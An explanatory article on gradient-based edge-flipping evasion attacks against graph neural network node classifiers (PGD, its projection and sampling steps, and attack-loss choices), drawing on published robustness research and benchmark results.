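# Gradient-based whole-graph evasion attacks on graph neural networks: PGD, PRBCD and GreedyRBCD

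## What is a whole-graph evasion attack on a graph neural network?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about the nodes of a graph. It combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. Typical uses are sorting scientific papers by topic, predicting customer types in an online shop's network and working out a protein's role.

A whole-graph evasion attack adds or removes a small number of edges in the graph that a trained GNN receives as input, so that the model misclassifies as many nodes as possible. The hard part is choosing which edges to change. *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) adapted a standard optimisation method, projected gradient descent (PGD), to choose them. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) introduced two successors,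 PRBCD and GreedyRBCD, that work on far larger graphs.

### Node classification and the GCN layer

Most experiments in this field use citation networks. Each node is a paper, each edge is a citation between two papers, and each paper belongs to one class, its topic. Cora ML, a dataset that recurs throughout the literature, has 2,810 papers, 7,981 edges and seven topics. (The similarly named Cora is a different dataset, with 2,708 papers.)

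Two matrices describe such a network. The feature matrix X has one row per paper, recording the words the paper contains. The adjacency matrix A has one row and one column per paper, with Aᵢⱼ = 1 if papers i and j share an edge and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually ignore the direction of a citation, which makes A symmetric. The topics of a few papers are known, and predicting the rest is called node classification.

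The standard model for this is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. One GCN layer computes, for every node i,

hᵢ′ = σ( Σⱼ hⱼW / √(dᵢdⱼ) )

Here hⱼ is the list of numbers that currently describes node j (in the first layer, its row of X), W is a matrix of learned weights and σ is a simple non-linear function. The sum runs over node i and all its neighbours, and d is a node's number of neighbours plus one. The layer takes a kind of weighted average over the neighbourhood. Dividing by √(dᵢdⱼ), which is called degree normalisation, makes a neighbour with few edges count for more than one with many. Kipf and Welling stack two such layers and turn the final scores into class probabilities with a softmax. A node's prediction then depends on everything up to two steps away.

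Averaging helps because papers tend to cite papers on their own topic, which is called homophily. Averaging also gives anyone who can change the edges control over part of every node's input.

### What one edge can do

A small example has five papers, two on theory and three on neural networks. Each paper has a single feature, which is positive if the paper's wording is typical of theory and negative if it is typical of neural networks. The model is one GCN layer with W = 1 and no σ, and it predicts "theory" when the score is above zero. The attacker adds one edge, between papers 1 and 5.

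| Paper | True topic | Feature | Original neighbours | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | theory | 0.2 | 2 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 2 | theory | 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 3 | neural networks | −0.6 | 4 | −0.63 | −0.63 |
| 4 | neural networks | −0.8 | 3, 5 | −0.92 | −0.84 |
| 5 | neural networks | −1.0 | 4 | −0.83 | −0.53 |

Before the attack, papers 1 and 2 both have d = 2, so paper 1 scores 0.2/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.30. The new edge raises d to 3 for papers 1 and 5. Paper 1's score falls to 0.2/3 + 0.4/√6 − 1.0/3 = −0.10, so the model now classifies it as a neural networks paper, even though neither the paper's wording nor the model has changed.

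The scores of papers 2 and 4 also changed, although neither gained or lost an edge, because each has a neighbour whose degree changed. The choice of edge matters too. Linking paper 1 to paper 3 instead would also have joined a theory paper to a neural-networks paper, but paper 1's score would have dropped to 0.03 and the prediction would have stayed correct.

A model's adversarial accuracy is the share of nodes it still classifies correctly after an attack. Here the attack lowers accuracy from 100% to 80%, or four out of five nodes. A lower adversarial accuracy means a stronger attack.

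### The threat model

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

An **evasion** attack changes the graph at test time, after training has ended and the weights are fixed. A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so that the model learns bad weights. The two can need quite different edge changes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) poisoned the Cora ML graph by modifying 25% of its edges. A model trained on the clean graph had 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. A model trained on the poisoned graph had only 52% accuracy, even on the clean graph. Nearly all the harm came through training, so the same edge changes would have been almost useless as an evasion attack.

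In the usual citation benchmark, the model trains on the same graph that contains the test nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) therefore argues that evasion's assumption of fixed weights is unrealistic, since anyone who tampers with the graph also tampers with the training data. This objection is fair for the benchmark but weaker for an operator who trains a model once and then keeps applying it to a changing graph.

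A **global** attack aims to cause errors anywhere in the graph, with one budget for all of them. A local attack targets a single node. Nettack, proposed by Zügner and colleagues, is local and can even attack its target indirectly, by changing only other nodes. A global attacker must also decide which nodes to target, since using ten flips to change one robust prediction is wasteful if the same flips could change ten weak ones.

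A **white-box** attacker knows the graph, the features, the model's weights and the true labels. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) also describes progressively more restricted settings. A black-box attacker sees only the model's predictions, with or without confidence scores. In the most restricted setting, the attacker can query the model on some samples but has to attack others.

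**Budget.** The attacker may make at most Δ edge flips, where a flip adds an absent edge or removes a present one. Papers usually state the limit as a fraction ε of the graph's m edges, so that Δ = εm. The limit is there to keep the changes hard to notice, and some authors add further constraints, for example that no node may lose its last edge. (Counts need some care. Each flip changes two entries of a symmetric matrix, and Geisler and colleagues list Cora ML with 15,962 edges because they count both directions.)

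Few real attackers know as much as a white-box attack assumes. Dai and colleagues give the example of a criminal who connects to respectable people on a social network to look creditworthy. That person can easily add links but does not have the lender's model weights. Researchers assume full knowledge because the results are meant for the defender. A fully informed attacker can do anything a less informed one could do within the same budget, so a model that withstands the best possible white-box attack will withstand any attack within that budget.

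Geisler and colleagues point out that their attacks are approximate and not guaranteed to find the best possible perturbation, so the adversarial accuracy they measure is only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. A defence may therefore appear robust only because the attack's search was poor.

### The search problem

Write the attacker's choices as a matrix P of the same size as A, with Pᵢⱼ = 1 if the attacker flips the pair (i, j) and 0 otherwise. The attacked graph is A ⊕ P, where ⊕ is "exclusive or": a 1 in P turns a 0 in A into a 1, and a 1 into a 0. With f for the trained model and θ for its fixed weights, the problem is

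maximise over P: the number of errors of f_θ(A ⊕ P, X)

subject to: every Pᵢⱼ is 0 or 1, and at most Δ pairs have Pᵢⱼ = 1.

The five-paper example has ten pairs, so an attacker with one flip can try all ten. Cora ML has 2,810 × 2,809 / 2 = 3,946,645 pairs. A 5% budget allows 399 flips, and there are roughly 10¹⁷⁶⁶ ways to choose 399 pairs out of 3.95 million. A computer testing a billion graphs a second for the age of the universe would test fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

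The attacker also cannot judge each flip once, in isolation, and keep the best 399, because flips interact. A new edge changes the degrees of the two nodes it connects, which changes the weight of every other edge those nodes have.

The number of errors is also a poor guide for a step-by-step search, because most single flips do not change it. In the example, linking paper 1 to paper 3 lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.03, nearly all the way to a wrong answer, but the error count stayed at zero. Gradient-based attacks therefore maximise a smoother substitute, the attack loss, which also reflects changes that do not yet cause an error. A common choice is cross-entropy, which grows as the model's confidence in the correct class falls.

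### Two baselines: DICE and the greedy gradient attack

Papers on PGD and its successors usually compare them with two simpler methods.

DICE stands for "disconnect internally, connect externally". Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016), in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network*, devised it for people who want to hide their group from community-detection software. Members drop some of their links to each other and add links to outsiders. When used to attack GNNs, DICE works with classes instead of communities. It removes random edges between nodes of the same class and adds random edges between nodes of different classes until the budget runs out. Geisler and colleagues use 60% of the budget for additions, while Zügner and Günnemann choose randomly between adding and removing for each change.

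DICE doesn't use the model, but it does need the true labels, so sources classify it differently. Geisler and colleagues describe it as a black-box attack, while *DeepRobust* (2020), a software library of attacks and defences, lists it as white-box. DICE is still used for its original purpose of hiding communities, and *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026) takes it as the baseline for hiding a community from a GNN.

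DICE is a weak attack, which makes it a useful control. It measures how much damage comes from mixing up the classes without searching for the right edges. On Cora ML, about 87% of the flips chosen by Zügner and Günnemann's strongest poisoning attack fitted the DICE pattern (71% were additions between classes and 15% were removals within one). Yet at a 5% budget, their attack raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%, while DICE raised it only to 18.0%, so flipping the right kind of edge accounts for only a small part of the damage.

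The second baseline uses the model's gradient to pick the edges. Dai and colleagues introduced a version under the name GradArgmax. Geisler and colleagues call theirs greedy FGSM, after the fast gradient sign method, a well-known attack on image classifiers. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the model on the current graph and compute the attack loss.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every entry of A, including the zeros. This is possible because the GCN formula accepts any number as an edge weight, so the loss has a slope even at a pair with no edge.
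3. Multiply each gradient by 1 − 2Aᵢⱼ. This leaves the sign alone for absent edges, which can only be added, and reverses it for present edges, which can only be removed. The result estimates how much a flip would raise the loss.
4. Flip the pair with the highest estimate, update A, and start again until Δ flips are done.

On Cora ML, an attacker with a budget of 399 flips would have to run the model about 1.6 billion times to try every candidate flip at every step. The greedy attack needs only 399 gradient computations, but it estimates the effect of each flip instead of measuring it. The gradient gives the slope at an entry's current value, while a flip moves that entry all the way from 0 to 1 or back.

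Even so, it does much better than DICE. The table gives the accuracy of an undefended GCN at a 5% budget. The figures for Cora and Citeseer (another citation network) are converted from error rates reported by Xu and colleagues, and those for Cora ML come from Geisler and colleagues. The two teams used different data splits and versions of the greedy attack, so accuracies can be compared only within a row.

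| Dataset | No attack | DICE | Greedy gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.8% | 81.1% | 74.8% |
| Citeseer | 71.1% | 70.2% | 65.4% |
| Cora ML | 82.7% | 81.7% | 71.3% |

With twice the budget on Cora ML, DICE brings accuracy down to 80.9% and the greedy attack to 64.1%.

The greedy attack has two weaknesses. First, it chooses one flip at a time and rarely undoes one, even when later flips have made it pointless. PGD instead adjusts all possible flips together by letting each take a value between 0 and 1. Second, the greedy attack needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use, like PGD's, grows with the square of the number of nodes.

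## How does PGD turn edge flips into a continuous problem?

The greedy attack uses gradients only to rank the possible flips, and it makes each flip in full. In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann wrote that an ordinary gradient update is "neither possible nor well-suited for problems with discrete data", because an edge either exists or doesn't and so cannot change by a small step. They also objected that small steps on every entry would turn a mostly empty adjacency matrix into one full of fractions.

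Xu and colleagues accepted the fractions during the search and removed them at the end. Their attack, PGD, works as follows:

1. Give every pair of nodes a flip probability p between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to all the flip probabilities, and move each one in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result: move it to the nearest point at which every probability lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most Δ.
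4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Use the final probabilities to draw several complete sets of flips at random. Discard the sets that exceed the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest.

(Xu and colleagues write s where this account writes p, and they minimise a loss, hence the "descent" in the name. With the sign reversed, as here, the steps go uphill.)

### Fractional edges

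Xu and colleagues write the attacked graph as

A′ = A + C ∘ S, with C = Ā − A

S is the matrix called P in the search problem above. The symbol ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Ā is the adjacency matrix of the complement graph, with a 1 wherever two different nodes have no edge. C therefore contains +1 for every absent edge and −1 for every present one. Its diagonal is zero, so the attacker cannot link a node to itself.

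When S contains only zeros and ones, this formula gives the same graph as the "exclusive or" in A ⊕ P. In the five-paper example, papers 1 and 5 have no edge, so a flip gives 0 + 1 = 1. Papers 1 and 2 have an edge, so a flip gives 1 − 1 = 0. Unlike "exclusive or", the formula also works for values between 0 and 1. With a flip probability of p, an absent edge gets weight p and an existing edge gets weight 1 − p. The off-diagonal entries of C equal 1 − 2Aᵢⱼ, so C also applies the sign correction from step 3 of the greedy attack.

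The relaxed problem is then

maximise over p: f(p), the attack loss added up over the nodes

subject to: every p lies between 0 and 1, and all the p together sum to at most Δ.

Each pair of nodes has its own p, so Cora, with 2,708 papers, has 3,665,278 values of p. An attacker who can change only some of the edges can fix p at 0 for the rest, and the method otherwise stays the same.

A GCN has no trouble with a fractional edge. Suppose the attacker gives the pair (1, 5) in the five-paper example a flip probability of p. The new edge then passes on only a fraction p of paper 5's feature and adds only p to the degrees of papers 1 and 5. Paper 1's score becomes

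0.2/(2 + p) + 0.4/√(2(2 + p)) − p/(2 + p)

| p | Score of paper 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | −0.39 |
| 0.75 | −0.03 | −0.32 |
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.27 |

The score now falls smoothly and crosses zero at about p = 0.66. The table also shows why the greedy attack's estimate is wrong. At p = 0 the slope is −0.60, so a straight-line estimate puts the score at −0.30 after a full flip. The true value is −0.10, because increasing the edge's weight also raises the degrees of its two endpoints, which weakens the edge's effect. PGD recomputes the slope after every step, so it can adjust.

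Every valid set of flips is also a valid point of the relaxed problem, so the highest loss in the relaxed problem is at least as high as the highest loss any real attack could reach. Xu and colleagues call this a convex relaxation, and the set of allowed probabilities is convex, but the loss comes from a neural network and can have many local peaks. Gradient steps may stop at any of these instead of reaching the maximum. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) later uses the same method to maximise a measure of how far the network's output moves. It accepts this limitation on the grounds that a local optimum can still produce an effective attack when the number of flips is small.

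### The gradient step

One run of the model forwards and one backwards give the slope of the loss for every pair at once. The attacker then computes

a = p + η∇f(p)

where ∇f(p) is the list of slopes and η is the step size. Xu and colleagues take 200 steps and set η to 200/√t at step t, so it shrinks from 200 at the start to about 14 at the end. Early steps can rearrange the whole attack, while late ones only refine it.

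A step size of 200 can work for variables confined between 0 and 1 because the slopes can be tiny. GraphWar, a software library that implements PGD, uses the same schedule and averages the cross-entropy over the nodes. If an edge affects only one of 2,708 nodes, and the slope of that node's loss is 1, the slope of the average is about 0.0004, so a step size of 200 moves the edge's flip probability by about 0.07. The right step size depends on the loss and the budget. GraphWar lowers its default from 200 to 0.1 for a loss based on the classification margin. Geisler and colleagues scale the step size in proportion to Δ so that they don't have to retune it whenever the budget changes.

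GraphWar starts with every p at 0, which is the unattacked graph, so its first slopes are the same ones the greedy attack would use for its first flip. The greedy attack flips only the pair with the largest slope, while PGD raises p for every pair with a positive slope.

Later researchers have applied the same loop to other inputs. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (2026) extends it to change edges and node features together, with a separate projection for the features. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) adapts it to multigraphs, in which two nodes can share several edges. The number of variables in this version grows with the number of edges times the number of nodes.

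### The projection

After a gradient step, some entries of a may be negative or greater than 1, and their sum may exceed the budget. The projection looks for the closest valid point, which means solving

minimise over p: ½ Σᵢ (pᵢ − aᵢ)²

subject to: 0 ≤ pᵢ ≤ 1 for every i, and Σᵢ pᵢ ≤ Δ.

The difficulty lies in the budget, since it ties all the pairs together. Xu and colleagues deal with it by the method of Lagrange multipliers, which replaces the constraint with a charge. Each unit of flip probability costs μ, where μ is at least 0, and the quantity to minimise becomes

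Σᵢ [ ½(pᵢ − aᵢ)² + μpᵢ ] − μΔ

For a given μ, each pair now has its own term in the sum and can be solved separately. The derivative of that term is pᵢ − aᵢ + μ, which is zero at pᵢ = aᵢ − μ. Each term is a parabola, so if this point lies outside the interval from 0 to 1, the best allowed value is the nearer end of the interval. The solution is therefore

pᵢ = clip(aᵢ − μ)

where clip turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1.

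It remains to find μ. The standard optimality conditions for such problems, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, require that the sum stays within the budget and that μ(Σᵢ pᵢ − Δ) = 0. The product can be zero in two ways:

- If μ = 0, there is no charge, and the answer is simply clip(a). This is valid when the clipped entries sum to at most Δ.
- If μ > 0, the budget must be used up exactly, so μ has to satisfy Σᵢ clip(aᵢ − μ) = Δ.

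The attacker clips the entries and checks their sum. If the sum is within the budget, the projection is finished. Otherwise, the attacker subtracts the same number μ from every original entry and clips again. The squared distance and the set of valid points are both convex, so the result is the unique closest valid point.

μ has no simple formula because it is not known in advance which entries will end up at 0 or 1. But the clipped sum never increases as μ grows, so bisection can find μ by repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the half that contains the answer. Xu and colleagues start with the interval from min(a) − 1 to max(a). Every entry becomes 1 at the lower end and 0 at the upper end, so the right value lies between them.

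Take five pairs with a = (1.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, −0.1) and a budget of Δ = 2. Clipping alone gives (1, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0), which sums to 2.7 and breaks the budget. The bisection then runs as follows:

| Interval for μ | Midpoint | Clipped sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.1 to 1.3 | 0.10 | 2.4 | over budget, so raise μ |
| 0.10 to 1.3 | 0.70 | 0.8 | under budget, so lower μ |
| 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.6 | under budget, so lower μ |
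| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.25 | 2.0 | exact |

With μ = 0.25, the projected point is p = (1, 0.65, 0.35, 0, 0). Bisection rarely finds the exact value of μ, as it does here. To find μ to within 0.00001, the tolerance in GraphWar, it needs at most 18 halvings from the same starting interval. The number of halvings depends on the width of the interval and the tolerance, not directly on the number of pairs, although each check of the sum takes longer on a larger graph. Geisler and colleagues also cap the number of halvings to guard against numerical instability on very large graphs.

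Scaling the clipped entries down in proportion would give (0.74, 0.67, 0.44, 0.15, 0), which also sums to 2 but lies further from a (a squared distance of 0.40, against 0.27 for the projection). Subtraction also leaves fewer fractional entries. The fourth drops to exactly 0, and the first stays at 1 because it had exceeded 1 by more than μ.

Once the budget is full, a pair's value can fall even if its own slope is zero. Suppose the next gradient step adds 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 to the second, third and fourth pairs and nothing to the others. The entries become (1, 0.75, 0.75, 0.3, 0), which sum to 2.8, so the projection subtracts 0.2 from each positive entry to give (0.8, 0.55, 0.55, 0.1, 0). The first pair falls from 1 to 0.8 only because others gained. This is how PGD withdraws flips that later changes have made less useful. It can also withdraw a flip that is still needed, if keeping that flip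 no longer improves the loss once the model misclassifies the node, which affects the choice of loss.

### From probabilities back to edges

The search usually ends with some probabilities between 0 and 1, but the attacker needs a graph where each edge is either present or absent. Xu and colleagues therefore flip each pair at random, independently of the others, with its own probability p. They took the idea from work on choosing which sensors to switch on in a network. *Sensor Selection for Estimation with Correlated Measurement Noise* (2015) describes relaxing yes-or-no choices to values from 0 to 1 in the same way, then either rounding them at random or keeping the largest.

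The projection guarantees only that the *expected* number of flips is within the budget. For p = (1, 0.65, 0.35, 0, 0) and Δ = 2, a random draw has four possible outcomes:

| Pairs flipped | Probability | Within budget? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.75% | yes, with one flip unused |
| 1 and 2 | 42.25% | yes |
| 1 and 3 | 12.25% | yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 22.75% | no |

The draw breaks the budget whenever it includes both uncertain pairs, which happens with probability 0.65 × 0.35 = 22.75%.

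Xu and colleagues therefore make 20 draws, reject those over the budget and keep the best of the rest. Their pseudocode ranks the draws by attack loss, but in their experiments they chose the graph with the highest misclassification rate. In the small example, 20 draws have about a 92% chance of including all three valid sets. When hundreds of probabilities are uncertain, 20 draws cover a negligible share of the possible sets, and the result depends more on how close the search has already brought the probabilities to 0 or 1.

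Rejection also leaves some of the budget unused, because it removes draws with too many flips and keeps those with too few. In the example, the accepted draws use 1.71 of the two flips on average. The relative loss is smaller with a large budget. At 399 flips, the 5% budget on Cora ML, the number of flips in a draw has a standard deviation of at most 20.

All 20 draws can also fail. If the probabilities sum exactly to a whole-number budget, at least half of all draws are valid, and the chance of 20 failures in a row is less than one in a million. But bisection finds μ only approximately. An error of 0.00001 in μ, spread over a million nonzero entries, changes the expected number of flips by ten. On a large graph, an error that raises this number may cause most draws to exceed the budget. GraphWar stops with an error if none of the 20 draws is valid.

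Geisler and colleagues fixed this by replacing the first random draw with the Δ pairs that have the highest probabilities. This set always respects the budget and uses all of it as long as enough probabilities are above zero. In the example, it consists of pairs 1 and 2. They report that the change also makes the attack stronger but may introduce bias. The remaining draws still matter because the highest-ranked pairs need not work best together. Two flips may each have a high probability because either would change the same prediction, in which case making both wastes one. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* takes only the highest entries, while *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* keeps the random sampling. With either method, the final graph can do less damage than the fractional one.

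### Results on Cora and Citeseer

Xu and colleagues tested PGD on a GCN with a budget of 5% of the edges. They trained the model on 140 labelled papers for Cora and 120 for Citeseer, and tested it on 1,000 papers from each. They repeated every experiment on five different training and test splits. The table gives the average percentage of test papers that the fixed model misclassified, with the standard deviation across the splits.

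| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 ± 0.1 | 28.9 ± 0.3 |
| DICE | 18.9 ± 0.2 | 29.8 ± 0.4 |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 ± 0.3 | 31.2 ± 0.5 |
| Greedy gradient attack | 25.2 ± 0.2 | 34.6 ± 0.3 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 28.0 ± 0.1 | 36.0 ± 0.2 |
| PGD with Carlini–Wagner loss | 27.8 ± 0.4 | 37.1 ± 0.5 |

(The Carlini–Wagner loss, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, uses the classification margin instead of cross-entropy.)

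On Cora, PGD with cross-entropy caused 98 additional errors per 1,000 test papers, compared with 70 for the greedy attack and 7 for DICE. On Citeseer it caused 71, against 57 for the greedy attack and 9 for DICE. The gaps between PGD and the greedy attack are several times larger than the variation between splits.

The greedy attack is the fairest comparison because it also works on fixed weights. Meta-Self, Zügner and Günnemann's poisoning attack, also flips one edge at a time, but it ranks flips by their effect on a model retrained on the changed graph. Its weaker result against a model that isn't retrained is therefore unsurprising.

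PGD adjusts all the flips together, can reverse earlier choices and picks the best of 20 final graphs. Any of these could explain part of its lead, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The lead was smaller when Geisler and colleagues ran both attacks with cross-entropy on a GCN for Cora ML. A 5% budget lowered accuracy to 77.1% with the greedy attack and 76.7% with PGD, and a 10% budget lowered it to 73.6% and 72.0%. (The greedy attack's 71.3% at a 5% budget, given earlier, comes from a different loss.) PGD led by 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 on Cora in the original experiment.

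The attacker in the 2019 set-up is weaker than a true white-box attacker because it doesn't use the true topics of the test nodes. The attack loss needs a label for every node it targets, and for the test nodes Xu and colleagues used the predictions of a separately trained model. Zügner and Günnemann had done the same for Meta-Self, reasoning that an attacker would not have the test labels. The clean error rate on Cora is 18.2%, so roughly one label in six is likely to be wrong. For papers with a wrong label, the attack pushes the model away from a mistake and may even correct it. The reported error rates compare the model with the true topics, as the 18.2% for the unattacked graph shows. PGD evidently does damage without perfect labels, but its results here don't measure what an attacker with the true labels could achieve.

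### Attacking a model that retrains

So far the weights have stayed fixed. Xu and colleagues also designed a version for a model that retrains in response to the changed graph, which makes it a kind of poisoning attack. The attacker chooses flips that raise the loss, while training chooses weights W that lower it:

maximise over p, minimise over W: f(p, W)

They call this the min-max attack because, under their sign convention, the attacker minimises the objective and training maximises it. The algorithm alternates between training and attacking. It first holds the flip probabilities fixed and takes some ordinary training steps on the weights (20 in the experiments). It then holds the new weights fixed and takes one PGD step on the flip probabilities, including the projection. At the end, it draws the final edges as PGD does.

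Meta-Self instead accounts for retraining by computing a meta-gradient, the gradient of the attacker's loss after a complete training run. This requires tracing each edge's effect through every step of that run. The min-max attack avoids this computation because the attacker and the training use the same loss. If training has reached a minimum, a small change in the weights leaves the loss unchanged to first order, so the attacker can ignore how the weights would respond to a small change in p. Twenty training steps may not reach a minimum, in which case the shortcut is only approximate.

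Xu and colleagues evaluated the min-max attack against both the original fixed model and the retrained one, again with 5% of the edges. The figures are misclassification rates in percent:

| Attack | Cora, fixed | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, fixed | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 29.6 | 31.2 | 39.7 |
| Min-max with cross-entropy | 26.4 | 30.8 | 34.1 | 37.5 |
| Min-max with Carlini–Wagner loss | 26.0 | 30.5 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

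Against the fixed model, both min-max versions do worse than PGD, which reaches 28.0% on Cora and 36.0% or more on Citeseer. PGD can tailor its flips to one set of weights, while the min-max attack has to find flips that still work as the weights change.

Against the retrained model, the min-max attack does slightly better than Meta-Self on Cora and slightly worse on Citeseer. Xu and colleagues caution that this comparison is "not quite fair", because the retrained weights may be suboptimal and cause errors of their own. They give no error rate for a model retrained on the clean graph, so readers can't tell how much of the 30.8% error rate on Cora comes from the changed edges and how much from poor training. The fixed-model results don't have this problem, since the weights are the same before and after the attack.

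Alternating between updates to the flips and the weights can also fail to converge. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review with its own poisoning experiments, used the cross-entropy min-max attack on Cora and Citeseer as the most destructive of Xu and colleagues' variants. The attack did not converge on Polblogs, a network of political blogs, so the review used PGD with cross-entropy instead.

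## Which loss should the attack maximise?

The attacker wants to lower the model's accuracy but cannot follow the gradient of accuracy, because that gradient is zero almost everywhere. In the five-paper example, the number of errors jumps from zero to one when the flip probability of the edge between papers 1 and 5 reaches about 0.66. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump and doesn't exist at the jump itself, so a gradient step would never move the flip probability. (Methods that search without gradients can use accuracy directly.)

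PGD and the greedy attack both need an attack loss, and the choice of loss can matter more than the choice between the two attacks. On Cora ML with a 10% budget, Geisler and colleagues used the greedy attack to lower a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 73.6% with cross-entropy, and to 64.1% with a different loss.

### Why cross-entropy wastes a shared budget

For one node, cross-entropy is −log q_y, where y is the correct class and q_y is the probability the model assigns to it. (The letter p still stands for flip probabilities.) Training usually minimises cross-entropy, so the obvious attack is to maximise it.

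This works reasonably well against a single target. An attack on one image or one node has its own budget, and it has no better use for that budget than lowering q_y further. But cross-entropy can still mislead when there are more than two classes. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the other two classes 0.35 and 0.25. The prediction is right and the loss is 0.92. If an attack changes these probabilities to 0.42, 0.45 and 0.13, the prediction is wrong but the loss has fallen to 0.87. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, therefore reject cross-entropy as inconsistent, meaning that a higher value doesn't always indicate a stronger attack. For single targets, they use the difference between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class.

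A global attack has a bigger problem because many nodes share one budget and the attack loss sums their individual losses. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so it can keep growing at nodes that the model already misclassifies. Lowering q_y from 0.10 to 0.01 at such a node adds 2.30 to the loss without changing any prediction. With two classes, lowering q_y from 0.55 to 0.45 causes a new error but adds only 0.20.

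Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*, trace the problem to the logarithm. By the chain rule,

∇(−log q_y) = −(1/q_y) ∇q_y

so cross-entropy multiplies each node's gradient by 1/q_y. The factor is 10 for a node with q_y = 0.1 and only 2.5 for one with q_y = 0.4. This creates a vicious circle, in which flips aimed at a low-confidence node lower its confidence further and so increase its influence on the next choice. Liu and colleagues studied poisoning, but the derivation is the same for a fixed model.

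The factor 1/q_y overstates the effect somewhat, because a probability close to zero is hard to move. If z_y is the model's score for the correct class before the softmax, the slope of q_y with respect to z_y is q_y(1 − q_y). Multiplying by 1/q_y leaves 1 − q_y. The influence of a misclassified node therefore approaches 1 as q_y approaches zero, rather than growing without limit or fading.

Geisler and colleagues looked for this waste in actual attacks. They used a one-layer GCN on a directed graph, where each changed edge affects the prediction of only one node, so they could see which nodes the attack had targeted. On PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 papers, PGD with cross-entropy and a 1% budget used many of its flips on papers that the model had already misclassified. In some runs, accuracy fell during the first steps and then recovered almost to its original level, even though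 the loss kept rising. The effect was weaker for GCNs with two or three layers on undirected graphs, where every flip affects both endpoints and the change spreads to their neighbours.

### Seven losses

Geisler and colleagues compared seven attack losses. Most of them use the logit margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

u = z_y − max z_c, where the maximum is over all classes c ≠ y

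The logit margin is positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. Every formula in the table is a quantity for the attacker to maximise.

| Loss | Formula for one node |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log q_y |
| Margin | −u |
| Carlini–Wagner | min(−u, 0) |
| Non-target cross-entropy | log of the highest q_c with c ≠ y |
| ELU margin | −ELU(u) |
| Masked cross-entropy | −log q_y if the prediction is right; otherwise the node is left out |
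| Tanh margin | −tanh(u) |

ELU(u), the exponential linear unit, equals u when u is positive and eᵘ − 1 when u is negative. The attack averages masked cross-entropy over the nodes that the model currently classifies correctly, and the other losses over all target nodes.

The losses differ in how much influence they give each node. The gradient for an edge flip is a sum over the nodes that the flip affects, where each term is the slope of the node's loss multiplied by the flip's effect on that node's scores. A node whose loss has a large slope therefore strongly influences which edges the attack chooses.

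In a two-class example, the model gives the correct classes of three nodes probabilities of 0.10, 0.55 and 0.95. The first node is already misclassified, the second is barely classified correctly, and the third is classified correctly with high confidence. Their logit margins are −2.20, 0.20 and 2.94. The next table gives the size of each loss's slope with respect to z_y, before dividing by the number of nodes.

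| Loss | q_y = 0.10 | q_y = 0.55 | q_y = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-target cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| ELU margin | 0.11 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

An attacker with few flips should concentrate on the node at 0.55. Cross-entropy gives twice as much weight to the misclassified node, and the plain margin weights all three nodes equally. Carlini–Wagner and the ELU margin largely ignore the misclassified node but give the barely correct node and the confident one equal weight, while non-target cross-entropy gives the most weight to the confident one. Only masked cross-entropy and the tanh margin, the two losses that Geisler and colleagues propose, give the most weight to the node at 0.55.

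### When is a loss as good as accuracy?

Geisler and colleagues turned this intuition into two conditions. The conditions use the loss L of one node and its margin ψ, which is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class.

Definition 1. A loss for global attacks should satisfy:

- (I) ∂L/∂z_y = 0 whenever ψ < 0.
- (II) ∂L/∂z_y at ψ₀ is less than ∂L/∂z_y at ψ₁ whenever 0 < ψ₀ < ψ₁.

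Condition I means that misclassified nodes have no influence. In condition II the slopes are negative, because raising the correct class's score lowers the attacker's loss. A smaller value therefore means a steeper slope, and the slope must be steepest for nodes that are only just classified correctly.

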